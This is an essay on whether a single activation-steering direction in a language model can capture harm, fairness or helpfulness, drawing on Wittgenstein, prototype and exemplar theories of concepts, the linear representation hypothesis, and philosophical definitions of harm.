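# Can a Single Steering Direction Capture Harm, Fairness or Helpfulness?

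## Family resemblance and steering directions: the background

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model produces text, an engineer adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal state to make the output more polite, for example, or more inclined to refuse requests. The method treats a concept as a single direction in the space of the model's possible internal states. It is not obvious what a single direction for harm would represent. A racist insult, a scam email and instructions for building a weapon are all harmful, but the insult need not deceive anyone, the scam may be polite, and the instructions injure people only if someone follows them. Fairness and helpfulness raise the same difficulty. Equal shares can be fair, for example, but so can a larger share for whoever did more of the work.

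### Wittgenstein's games

On the classical model, the oldest account of concepts, a concept is a definition made up of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the stock example of a bachelor, who is an unmarried man. Being unmarried and being a man are both required, and together they are enough. The model was also supposed to cover truth, goodness, freedom and justice. If it covered harm too, a steering direction could point to whatever the definition names. But philosophers have produced very few definitions that other philosophers accept.

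Ludwig Wittgenstein thought it was a mistake to search for one feature shared by everything a word covers. In section 65 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), an imagined critic complains that he discusses many kinds of "language-games" but never says what makes them all language. Wittgenstein admits this and uses ordinary games to explain why he has nothing to add. He tells the reader not to assume that board games, card games, ball games and Olympic games must have something in common: "don't think, but look!" Not all games involve competition between players, since patience has only one player. Not all involve winning and losing, since a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it does neither. Chess and tennis both take skill, but very different kinds of skill. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but lacks most of the other features.

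Wittgenstein finds a network of overlapping similarities, like the similarities in build, eye colour, gait and temperament among members of a family. He also compares a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, not because one fibre runs the whole way. The instances of a family-resemblance concept resemble one another in this overlapping way, with no feature that all of them have. For example, take four items with the features ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD. Any two of them share two features, but no feature belongs to all four.

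Such a concept may also have no sharp boundary. Wittgenstein says that nobody has drawn a line between games and everything else, and that anyone can draw one for a special purpose, but people used the word without trouble before that. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area and held that an area with vague boundaries is no area at all. Wittgenstein replies that "Stand roughly there" is a usable instruction when the speaker points to a place in a city square. People explain "game" in much the same way, by giving examples and expecting the learner to apply the word to new cases. In section 77, he extends the point to ethics and suggests that "good" must have a family of meanings.

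In *Categorization*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Lupyan (2026) warns against treating family resemblance as a new rule of membership, under which something is a game if it shares enough features with other games. On Lupyan's reading, people who use a category impose a definition that suits their goals at the time. Similarly, someone who assembles a set of "harmful" texts to find a steering direction draws a boundary for a special purpose, and somebody with another purpose would assemble a different set.

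Psychologists built theories of concept membership on resemblance, including the prototype and exemplar models. In the prototype model, an item belongs to a concept if it is similar enough to the concept's average or ideal instance. In the exemplar model, people classify an item by its similarity to many stored instances, without relying on a summary of them.

### Activations, directions and steering

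A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token. An activation is a vector, or list, of some thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A direction is a way of moving through the space of these points, given by a vector of length one.

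The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to take the average activations on texts that show the concept and subtract the average on a contrast set of texts that do not. This method is called the difference in means. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, used it for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as formality and casualness. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair from a one-sentence description, and the researchers subtracted one side's average from the other's.

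The subtraction almost always produces a vector, whether the texts share a feature or only resemble one another in overlapping ways, so the existence of a "harm vector" is not evidence that all harms have a feature in common.

A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and six texts landed as follows.

| Text | Activation | Score, direction from all three harms | Score, direction from insults only |
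|---|---|---|---|
| Racist insult | (6, −1) | 4.2 | 6.08 |
| Scam email | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 2.55 |
| Weapon instructions | (0, 7) | 4.2 | −0.99 |
| Recipe | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −2.12 |
| Weather report | (−1, 0) | −0.8 | −0.99 |
| Thank-you note | (0, −1) | −0.6 | 0.14 |

The harmful activations average (3, 3) and the harmless ones (−1, 0). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.8, 0.6). To find how far an activation h lies along v, we multiply their matching coordinates and add the products. For the insult, that gives 6 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0.6 = 4.2.

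A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of this kind and compares it with a threshold. The weights often come from training on labelled examples and need not equal v. Any threshold between −0.6 and 4.2 separates the harmful texts from the harmless ones without error, so the two groups are linearly separable. Researchers usually report how well a probe separates two groups as an AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Here the harmful text scores higher in all nine comparisons, so the AUROC is 1.

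Steering uses the arrow to push. The engineer chooses a strength α and replaces h with

h' = h + αv

while the model runs; the vector αv is the steering vector. With α = 5 the weather report moves from (−1, 0) to (3, 3), which is exactly where the scam sits. The recipe and the thank-you note end up close by, at (2, 4) and (4, 2). But no strength brings any of the three within 3 units of the insult or the weapon instructions. The arrow came from all three harms, and pushing along it leads to one.

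Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. If the engineer had collected only insults, the difference in means would be (7, −1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with v. Weapon instructions alone would give (1, 7), which also has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with v, yet the two directions are at right angles to each other. As the last column of the table shows, the insult direction still separates the scam from the harmless texts but does not separate the weapon instructions from them, with an AUROC of 0.5.

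Real activations need not look like this, and their thousands of dimensions leave far more room for kinds of harm to agree or diverge. But real directions do depend on the examples used to compute them. With only eight stories per side, Scherbakov and colleagues found directions that separated unseen stories well (median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model). Two directions from separate batches of eight had a cosine similarity of just 0.39 to 0.47, so quite different directions can separate stories about equally well. The difference between them was mostly sampling noise and shrank with more data. At 128 stories per side the cosine similarity rose above 0.9, and directions from two halves of the full set were almost identical.

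A steering direction depends on the contrast set, even with more data. Scherbakov and colleagues treat a direction as determined by a pair of opposites rather than by the concept alone. Subtracting kindness from harm is different from subtracting neutral text from harm. Human categories may work similarly. Lupyan notes that when people name objects that are never in a kitchen, many say "toilet" or "bed", as if the alternative to a kitchen were another room of the house rather than the rest of the world.

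Researchers can also get a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a few active features from a large learned set. They then search the set for a feature that seems to match the concept. This method is attractive because nobody has to name the concept in advance. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, also describe methods that train a steering intervention directly for its effect. They cite a comparison in which sparse autoencoders steered less well than either the trained methods or the plain difference in means, though later work has improved sparse autoencoder steering by selecting features more carefully.

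### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. An early source of the idea was the finding that in some models the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matched the step from "king" to "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also found that the phrase did not mean the same thing in every paper.

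Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, distinguished two forms of the feature hypothesis by scope in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak form is that some concepts are directions, and the strong form is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and in a later review regretted not having been more confident that the strong form is wrong.

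Many examples support the weak form. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model's output focus more on the bridge. The strong form has counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week in a circle. A single direction cannot capture that order because Sunday has to lead back to Monday.

None of this settles whether harm is a direction. A defender of the weak form can answer any counterexample by saying that the concept was never among the "some", and evidence that sentiment is a direction tells us little about fairness. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to specify the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. To show how much the choice of concept matters, they cite researchers who trained linear probes on a small model of the board game Othello. The probes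 reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when they had to tell black pieces from white ones, but 99 per cent when they had to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's on the same board. So if "harm" turns out not to be a direction in some model, a neighbouring concept that nobody has thought to label might be.

The hypothesis also mixes claims of different kinds. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a model forms a representation and whether it uses it. A successful probe is evidence that the representation has formed, because a weighted sum of the activation reveals whether the concept is present. But the model may not rely on that information when it produces its answer, so researchers have to test for use by intervening on the activation and observing the output. Theoretical work joins measuring a concept and changing it in a single framework, but the derivation covers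 only the last layer of a model, while probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the related mathematical point that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Suppose the first coordinate of every activation in the table is doubled. A steering vector that moves harmless texts to harmful ones then needs its first entry doubled, while a probe needs its first weight halved to give the same scores, so two lists that were identical at the start now differ. Evidence about reading a concept from activations therefore does not automatically apply to writing it into them.

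### Three tests of capture

To say that a direction "captures" harm can accordingly mean at least three things, and each calls for its own test.

A direction passes the sorting test if the position of an activation along it separates instances of the concept from the rest, including kinds of instance that weren't used to find the direction. The last condition is especially important for a family-resemblance concept, as the insult direction showed, but it is easy to skip. Scherbakov and colleagues held out whole languages and genres when they computed their directions, and the median AUROC on the missing group was still at least 0.997. That is impressive, but leaving out a kind of harm is a harder test than leaving out a language or genre, because a Spanish fable and an English memo can both be about the same kind of cruelty.

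In the steering test, adding the direction must change the model's behaviour in the intended way across all kinds of instance. Scherbakov and colleagues steered three models on 1,035 of their pairs and had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept expression, relevance and fluency. The best settings averaged between 1.18 and 1.27. Steering clearly had an effect, but such an average could hide a direction that works on insults but not on scams. Ostermann and colleagues add that successful steering does not show that anyone has captured the model's underlying reasoning, and that it can disturb unrelated behaviour when several concepts are entangled in the same activations.

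The final test is structure, which requires the direction to preserve the concept's degrees, its subtypes and its relations to other concepts. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and the same question applies to harm and its varieties. In the invented table, the insult, the scam and the weapon instructions all score 4.2, so the direction correctly classifies all three as harmful but doesn't distinguish between them. Giving them different scores would not help much. Because a score is a single number, a difference in kind, such as that between a scam and weapon instructions, would then look like a difference in degree.

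A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. A probe may detect a concept that the model never uses in composing its answer, in which case the direction can help classify inputs but can't steer the model. Conversely, a direction that makes a model apologise and decline might stop it from giving weapon instructions without helping to distinguish dangerous requests from innocent ones.

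## What three models of concepts predict about a single direction

Whether a single direction can capture a concept depends on how the concept's features combine, and the classical, prototype and exemplar models differ on this point. One direction might separate harms from everything else even if harms have no feature in common, and a clean definition doesn't guarantee that one direction will be enough.

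### A direction without a common feature

If a concept consists of all items with at least three of six yes/no features, A to F, then an item with only A, B and C and an item with only D, E and F are both members, although they have none of these features in common. A single weighted sum can still sort all 64 possible patterns of features without error. If each feature has a weight of 1, and an item's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has, the 42 members score 3 or more and the 22 non-members score 2 or less, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. These weights form a vector that points equally along all six feature axes.

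The members could be said to share one property, that of having at least three features on the list. Wittgenstein considered a similar suggestion, that the instances of a concept share the disjunction of all their common properties, and replied that this was only playing with words. But the direction measures this kind of property, because a linear probe adds up pieces of evidence and doesn't need any one of them to be present in every instance. If a language model separately represents deception, threats, slurs and dangerous materials, a weighted sum of the four could flag many harmful texts that have little to do with one another.

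The example is simpler than real cases because it comes with a complete list of features and an exact rule for counting them. Lupyan's warning against turning family resemblance into a membership rule applies here. But the example still shows that the lack of a common feature doesn't rule out a direction.

### A definition without a direction

A single direction can capture many definitions, including any that simply list conditions, because the threshold can be set high enough that only a case meeting all of them passes. For "bachelor", "unmarried" and "man" can each have a weight of 1, with the threshold at 1.5.

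Other definitions depend on how two features relate. "Treat like cases alike and unlike cases differently" is a clean definition of fairness, whether or not it is a good theory. Suppose two people ask for help, and the raw features are whether they get the same treatment and whether they have the same need.

| Same treatment | Same need | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | No |
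| 0 | 1 | No |

No weighted sum can separate the fair cases from the unfair ones among these four. Let the weights be t for treatment and n for need. The fair cases score t + n and 0, and the unfair cases score t and n, so both pairs total t + n. If both fair cases were above the threshold and both unfair cases below it, the fair total would have to be larger. The difference in means doesn't even give a direction, because both groups average (0.5, 0.5) and subtracting one from the other gives zero.

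The problem disappears once a model computes a new feature, "treatment matches need", which is 1 in the first two rows and 0 in the others. A direction along that feature alone sorts the cases perfectly. Language models compute new features from layer to layer, so a concept might have no usable direction in an early layer and an excellent one in a later layer.

The Othello model is a real example of this pattern. A piece is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Colour depends on whether two features match, just as fairness does in the table. That would explain why linear probes identify a piece's owner much more accurately than its colour. So if a probe for fairness fails, the definition may still be right, and the model may represent everything the definition mentions.

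### The difference in means is a prototype classifier

In *Theories*, a chapter of a textbook on concepts, Murphy (2002) describes a prototype as a list of weighted features. For weapons, "can do harm" has a large weight and "made of metal" a small one. An item's score rises for each feature it shares with the list and falls for each mismatch. The item counts as a member if its score exceeds some criterion, which is essentially how a linear probe classifies.

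The difference in means turns out to be a prototype classifier too. Let μ₊ be the average activation on examples of the concept and μ₋ the average on the contrast set. A prototype classifier assigns a new activation x to whichever average is nearer. Squaring the distances does not change which is smaller, so it is enough to look at the sign of

‖x − μ₋‖² − ‖x − μ₊‖² = 2x · (μ₊ − μ₋) + ‖μ₋‖² − ‖μ₊‖²

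Both squared distances contain x · x, which cancels, and the last two terms are constants. So x is nearer to the concept's average exactly when its score along μ₊ − μ₋ exceeds a threshold, which is the score of the point halfway between the two averages. Anyone who classifies texts by a difference in means with that threshold is using a prototype model.

But the score shows only which of two averages is nearer, not how close an instance is to the prototype and therefore how typical it is. In the invented example, the insult, the scam and the weapon instructions all score 4.2, but the scam is exactly at the harmful average and the other two are each 5 units away from it. If we push the scam another 5 units along the direction, its score rises to 9.2 even though it moves away from the prototype.

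### Typicality

For many everyday categories, a direction still ranks instances from typical to odd surprisingly well. The evidence comes from Rosch and Mervis (1975), who tested in *Family Resemblances* whether real categories have the overlapping structure that Wittgenstein described. They used 20 items each from furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Other people had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of its category. Guns and knives rated highest as weapons, for example, and words, feet and screwdrivers lowest.

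The researchers asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items each, with 90 seconds per item, and 20 students described each item. Four categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and two had none. Even the shared attributes were mostly useless as definitions. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit but also of bread.

Rosch and Mervis then gave each item a family resemblance score. They took every attribute the item had, counted how many of the 20 items in the category had it, and added up the counts. The ranking by this score correlated with the ranking by typicality at 0.84 for vegetables, 0.94 for weapons and in between for the other categories.

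Their score is a direction, although they did not describe it as one. Each item can be written as a vector x, with a 1 for each attribute it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The count for an attribute is then 20 times its average in the category, so an item's score is 20 x · μ₊. A single direction through the space of attributes therefore ranked the members of these categories in nearly the order that people did. That is encouraging for the structure test, at least for degrees. But the categories were all concrete nouns, and people may agree less about the attributes of an unfair decision than about those of a chair.

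The study also suggests how a researcher could choose bad examples for a direction. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had 2. For weapons, the figures were 9 and 0. Rosch and Mervis thought people felt sure that a category must have many common attributes, even when they could not name one without a counterexample, because they were thinking of the best examples. A researcher collecting "harmful" texts could make the same mistake. If only obvious cases come to mind, their average will reflect what those cases share, and the resulting direction may do well on other obvious cases but miss unusual ones.

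Typicality also depends on what lies outside the category. To study this under controlled conditions, Rosch and Mervis invented categories of letter strings. One ran from JXPHM through XPHMQ and PHMQB to QBLFS, changing one letter at each step, so no letter appeared in all six strings and the two ends had none in common. Students saw the letters of each string in scrambled order. While learning such categories, the students made an average of 2.8 errors on the central strings and 5.5 on those at the ends, and they later ranked the central strings as better examples.

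In another set of categories, every string overlapped equally with the other members of its category, and students found none of them clearly more typical. Rosch and Mervis then taught the same strings to new students, adding a contrast category that used some of the same letters. The average typicality rank was 5.3 for the strings that shared the fewest letters with the contrast category and 1.8 for those that shared the most, where 6 is the most typical. The contrast set of a steering direction matters in the same way, since a text that looks like a central case of harm next to recipes may look marginal next to crime reporting.

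But a concept may be held together by an explanation that links its features, rather than by overlap. In *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987) gave students ten drawings of animals built around two opposite prototypes and asked them to divide the drawings into two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural. In the first experiment, every student sorted by a single feature, such as the number of legs, and none by overall resemblance. Sorting by overall resemblance became fairly common only when background knowledge connected the features. Harms may also belong together because an explanation links their features, in which case a sum that treats the features as independent leaves out the link.

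### Stored instances and exceptions

The exemplar model does without an average. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, gave it an exact rule. To compare two items, go through their features, write 1 for every match and a number s between 0 and 1 for every mismatch, and multiply the results. Two items that differ on m features then have a similarity of sᵐ. (The full theory allows a different s for each feature, and a smaller one if people attend to the feature.) The evidence that x belongs to category A is

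E(A) = (summed similarity of x to the stored members of A) ÷ (summed similarity of x to all stored items)

and in the simplest version this is also the probability that a person answers "A".

Medin and Schaffer illustrate the rule with items that have four yes/no features. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. Most items in A have more ones than any item in B, but 0001 is an exception. Counting the ones and setting a threshold of 2.5 sorts the other five items correctly but puts 0001 in B. Here is how the exemplar rule treats 0001 when s = 0.1.

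| Stored item | Category | Mismatches with 0001 | Similarity to 0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | A | 3 | 0.001 |
| 1110 | A | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 0001 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 0000 | B | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0011 | B | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1100 | B | 3 | 0.001 |

The similarities add up to 1.0011 for A and 0.201 for B, so the evidence for A is 0.83. The rule also puts the other five items in the right category, with evidence between 0.90 and 0.98. The exception is classified correctly because that item is itself stored in memory. This advantage shrinks if memories blur, which Medin and Schaffer represent as a rise in s. At s = 0.4, the evidence for A falls to 0.56.

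No direction can match this, whatever its weights. Adding 1110 and 0001 feature by feature gives 1111, and so does adding 0011 and 1100. The two members of A must therefore have the same total score as the two members of B, which is the same problem that ruled out a single direction in the fairness example.

A model that remembers every example can still behave like a prototype model. If it measures similarity by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, as a linear probe does, its average similarity to the stored examples equals its similarity to their average. The exemplar model avoids this because its similarities fall steeply with each mismatch, so close neighbours count far more than distant ones. Murphy gives the example of an animal that closely resembles two dogs you remember and loosely resembles 25 possums. If the animal differs from each possum on three features,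 and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.25, the 25 possums together contribute only about 0.39, while the two dogs contribute nearly 2.

*Linear Separation and Learning*, a chapter of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969), compares the two strategies. The perceptron learns a weighted sum and a threshold, while the other procedure copies every example into memory. The perceptron works perfectly only on linearly separable data, whereas copying works on any data but needs enough memory to hold the full set.

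A linear probe can sort examples in many more ways when it uses real activations instead of four features. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a weighted sum and a threshold can divide 4,097 points in any way, provided the points have no special arrangement. A probe could therefore separate a few thousand texts perfectly even if someone had tossed a coin to decide which ones to label "harmful". This is another reason to hold out whole kinds of instance in the sorting test.

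### Do people find linearly separable concepts easier?

If people classify things by adding up evidence, they should learn linearly separable categories more easily than categories that no weighted sum can sort. If they rely on stored instances, learning should depend on whether items have close neighbours, not on separability itself.

Medin and Schaffer found early evidence that neighbours affect how people classify items. One of their experiments used nine training items that a weighted sum could sort. The prototype of category A would have been 1111. The item 1110 is closer to that prototype than 1010 is, but 1110 has one near neighbour in its own category and two in the other, while 1010 has two in its own and none in the other. MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, recount that people classified 1010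 more accurately, as the exemplar model predicts and the prototype model does not. So although a single direction could sort the items, people's errors did not resemble those of a single direction. MacLellan and colleagues account for the classic findings about as well or better with a model that arranges concepts in a tree, from broad groups to narrow ones, so exemplars are not the only possible explanation.

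Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) made a more direct comparison in *Linear separability in classification learning*. In four experiments, they found no evidence that linear separability was a major constraint on human classification. Their last experiment compared these categories.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable | 100, 010, 001 | 011, 101, 110 |
| Not linearly separable | 001, 011, 100 | 110, 010, 101 |

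In the top row, counting the ones is enough to separate the categories. In the bottom row no weights can separate them, because 011 and 100 add up to 111 and so do 010 and 101. The two rows have the same average number of shared features, both within and between categories, so neither pair of categories is more coherent overall. But the bottom row has more near neighbours within its categories and fewer across them.

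The participants learned to classify photographs of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and smile. Those given separable categories did no better than those given non-separable ones. This evidence is fairly weak, because each group had only 16 people and only 11 of the 32 managed two error-free runs through the items. The people with the non-separable categories were right 65 per cent of the time, about what they would have scored by using one feature alone.

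Smith, Murray and Minda (1997), in *Straight talk about linear separability*, raised the more fundamental objection that existing studies had mostly used very few items, in categories that were hard to tell apart. People may simply memorise six items, but they can hardly memorise every dog or chair they will ever see. When Smith, Murray and Minda repeated the studies with larger and better differentiated categories, both the data and their modelling suggested that prototypes and linear separability had a stronger influence. Rosedahl and Ashby (2022), in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*, add that the participants in the 1997 research did badly on the exceptions, which is what we would expect if they were relying on a weighted sum.

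In *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020) retested the three-feature categories of 1981 on 270 students, with more training and with plain geometric shapes instead of faces. This time the non-separable categories, which no direction can sort, were easier to learn. Students who learned them classified 80.6 per cent of items correctly during training and 92.3 per cent in the test afterwards, compared with 74.5 and 83.8 per cent for students who learned the separable categories. Of the 126 students who learned the non-separable categories, only three put both exceptions on the wrong side in the test, as a linear boundary would. Students who had learned the separable categories then saw the two prototypes, 000 and 111, for the first time and assigned them to the expected categories 53.7 per cent of the time, not reliably better than chance. Levering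 and colleagues also fitted several computer models to the results. An exemplar model reproduced the advantage of the non-separable categories, but a prototype model did not with any settings they tried.

The replication addresses the complaints about sample size and incomplete learning, but not Smith, Murray and Minda's objection, because the categories still had three members each and were still hard to tell apart. Their ratio on the usual measure of coherence was 1.25, where 1 means that the members of a category resemble outsiders as much as they resemble each other, and 2 indicates strong family resemblance. Levering and colleagues themselves warn that the result may not carry over to larger or clearer categories. Rosedahl and Ashby note that the non-separable categories have a shorter logical description than the separable ones, so the students may have benefited from a simpler rule.

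Rosedahl and Ashby's own experiment avoided rules that people can put into words. They asked 120 students to classify discs whose stripes varied continuously in width and angle. One group learned categories with a straight boundary, and another learned categories with a curved boundary that the researchers had matched for expected difficulty. By the end of 600 trials, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A third group, which learned categories with a straight boundary but more variation within each category, made errors 32 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the first group.

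On balance, people can learn concepts that no single direction sorts, and nobody has shown that learning a concept generally requires a straight boundary. Prototypes probably matter more when a category is large and clearly distinct from its neighbours. Harm is a large category, but it isn't always distinct, because a chemistry lesson and instructions for a poison can share most of their sentences. A direction for harm might therefore sort most cases well and fail mainly on exceptions. This prediction relies on an analogy with people, and language models may not classify as people do. Researchers have also compared prototypes with stored examples inside the models themselves.

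### Learning and adding a direction

With the six features from the start of the section, a direction can fail even though a perfect one exists. Suppose an engineer has only one example of the concept, ABC, and contrasts it with an item that has none of the features. The difference in means puts equal weight on A, B and C and no weight on D, E and F, so DEF, a full member of the concept, scores zero. More copies of ABC would not help. But averaging ABC and DEF, which together cover every feature, gives all six the same weight, and the resulting direction sorts all 64 patterns correctly.

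The failure may not show in an overall score. The direction from ABC alone has an AUROC of 0.83 across all the patterns, which looks good. But its AUROC for DEF by itself is 0.16, far worse than guessing, because DEF ties with seven of the non-members and scores below the other fifteen.

Examples that cover the category well fix the classification but may not fix the steering. Suppose ABC and DEF are the only members that occur, and the engineer computes a direction from both and adds it to an item with no features. All six features rise together. When each reaches 0.5, the total is 3 and a probe classifies the item as a member, although it doesn't closely resemble ABC or DEF. If the engineer keeps adding the direction until each feature reaches 1, the result is ABCDEF, which differs from ABC on three features, as many as the empty item does.

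The features of a real concept might not be compatible. Murphy's summary of "dog" contains "short hair", "long hair" and "hairless", each with its own weight, and no dog has all three. A summary of harm could contain both the politeness of a scam and the crudeness of a threat. Even compatible features have to fit together in the right way. As Murphy puts it, "a pile of bird features does not make a bird". The later layers of a language model might still turn such a mixture into an ordinary insult or scam, so this arithmetic shows only a risk of incoherent output.

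The exemplar model instead suggests pushing each item toward its nearest exemplar. An item that has only feature A is closest to ABC, so the push would add B and C. An item that has only D is closest to DEF, so the push would add E and F. These two pushes are at right angles, so any single steering vector that supplied both would also add features that each item's nearest exemplar lacks.

The three models therefore lead to different expectations for a single direction. The table assumes that an engineer computes the direction as a difference in means over a reasonable sample of examples.

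| | Classical model | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting test | Success on all kinds, including new ones, if the language model has computed the defining conditions in a form that adds up. Possible failure if the definition depends on a relation, such as a match, that the model has not computed. | Success on kinds that are nearer to the concept's average than to the contrast average. Failure on exceptions and on kinds whose features the examples did not cover. | Success where the members happen to lie on one side of a boundary. Failure on exceptions, even ones that the engineer included among the examples. |
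| Steering test | The same effect on every kind of instance, since all of them need the same conditions. | A push towards one average from every starting point. Good results for typical kinds, with a risk of blends that resemble no real instance. | Uneven results, because the right push depends on which stored instances are nearby. |
| Structure test | No degrees of membership to preserve. Subtypes depend on further features that the direction omits. Relations to other concepts follow from shared conditions. | Degrees of typicality roughly preserved among real instances, but subtypes merged. Relations to other concepts reflect overlapping features and vary with the contrast set. | Neighbourhoods and clusters lost, because a single score cannot record which instances are close to which. |

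## Whether harm, fairness and helpfulness have a common feature

A single direction is more likely to work on every kind of instance if harm, fairness and helpfulness have definitions. Philosophers test a proposed definition by looking for counterexamples, which are cases the definition wrongly excludes or wrongly includes. Of the three concepts, they have tested definitions of harm most thoroughly.

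### Harm as a comparison

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred. A scam email and an insult both count as harms on this account, because the scam victim would otherwise still have their savings and the insulted person would have had a better day. Both judgments depend on comparing the person's actual life with how it would otherwise have gone, and that comparison may not correspond to anything in the wording of the email or the insult. Weapon instructions fit the account less easily because they leave nobody worse off until someone uses them. Calling a text harmful often means only that it is likely to contribute to harm, so even a perfect definition of harm would need a clause about risk before it applied to texts.

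The account has trouble with cases where something else would have done similar damage anyway, which philosophers call pre-emption. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* gives a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he had not done that, he would have sprayed both eyes, although he could also have left Batman alone. Suppose Batman's well-being would be 10 if the Joker left him alone, 6 with one stinging eye and 2 with two. The spray leaves Batman at 6 when he would otherwise have been at 2, so the account does not count it as a harm, although intuitively it is one.

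The account also seems to count some things as harms that are not. Ben Bradley (2012), in *Doing Away with Harm*, imagines that Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the account Batman has harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman has merely failed to benefit him. Johansson and Risberg add an all-knowing being who believes that Robin is in pain. If the being had lacked this belief, Robin would not have been in pain and would have been better off. The belief therefore counts as a harm on the account, though it does nothing to Robin.

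Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the account against Bradley. If the Joker harms Robin by talking Batman out of the gift, then Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too, since the Joker's persuasion affects Robin only through it. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they more readily call an act harmful when they think it is wrong. To deal with pre-emption, he distinguishes harm overall from harm in some respect. For example, life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits the patient overall. In Bradley's pre-emption case, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Hanna replies that the heart attack harms Batman in some respect but probably not overall.

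These replies are reasonable, but they complicate the definition. Hanna gives four ways in which an event can harm someone in some respect: it is bad in itself, it brings about something bad, it prevents something good, or it belongs to a group of events that together do one of these things. He also considers a man who freely chokes a victim he would otherwise have freely dismembered. The original account implies that the choking benefits the victim, so Hanna adds a separate principle for free acts. It compares the choking with what would have happened if the man had not tried to hurt the victim at all. The definition now has a list joined by "or" and different rules for acts and events, so it starts to look like a description of a family of related cases.

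Other philosophers are still trying to fix the comparison. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* changes which alternatives count as relevant. In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Risberg and Johansson (2025) argue that another recent version fails when someone performs several actions at once.

### Harm as a bad state

Perhaps harm does not depend on a comparison. Seana Shiffrin holds that a harm is a state that clashes severely with a person's will. Rabenberg (2015), in another article titled *Harm*, objects that mice can be harmed although they probably have no will, and that a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud thwarts the child's will without harming her. The broader view that any bad state is a harm also fails. A genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence has been harmed, yet average intelligence is not a bad state. Conversely,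 a magician who replaces someone's lost arm with one that hurts whenever it is raised has caused a bad state without harming anyone.

*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) combines two accounts, so that people suffer a harm if they are worse off than before or if their well-being is negative. Two cases in Unruh's *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (2024) show why she wants both. A child born with a painful condition was never better off, so the condition can be a harm only if it makes the child's well-being negative. An exceptional athlete who takes a drug and becomes merely very good is not badly off, but still suffers a harm by being worse off than before.

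Critics object that the dead have no level of well-being, so death doesn't count as a harm under either half of Unruh's account. One of Unruh's replies is that death, strictly speaking, prevents benefits. Another is that a dying person loses the prospect of a longer life, which was already part of what made the person well off.

A case that Johansson and Risberg use against a related account seems to meet neither condition. A boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He stays exactly as well off as he was, and we can suppose his well-being is not negative, yet his mother has plainly harmed him. Unruh could say that he has lost the prospect of recovery, but to explain that loss she would have to refer to what would have happened without the drug, which would bring back the counterfactual comparison.

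### A thin definition with many grounds

No theory of harm that Bradley examined met all his requirements, one of which was that a theory identify a common core in all harms. He concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theorists should stop using the concept.

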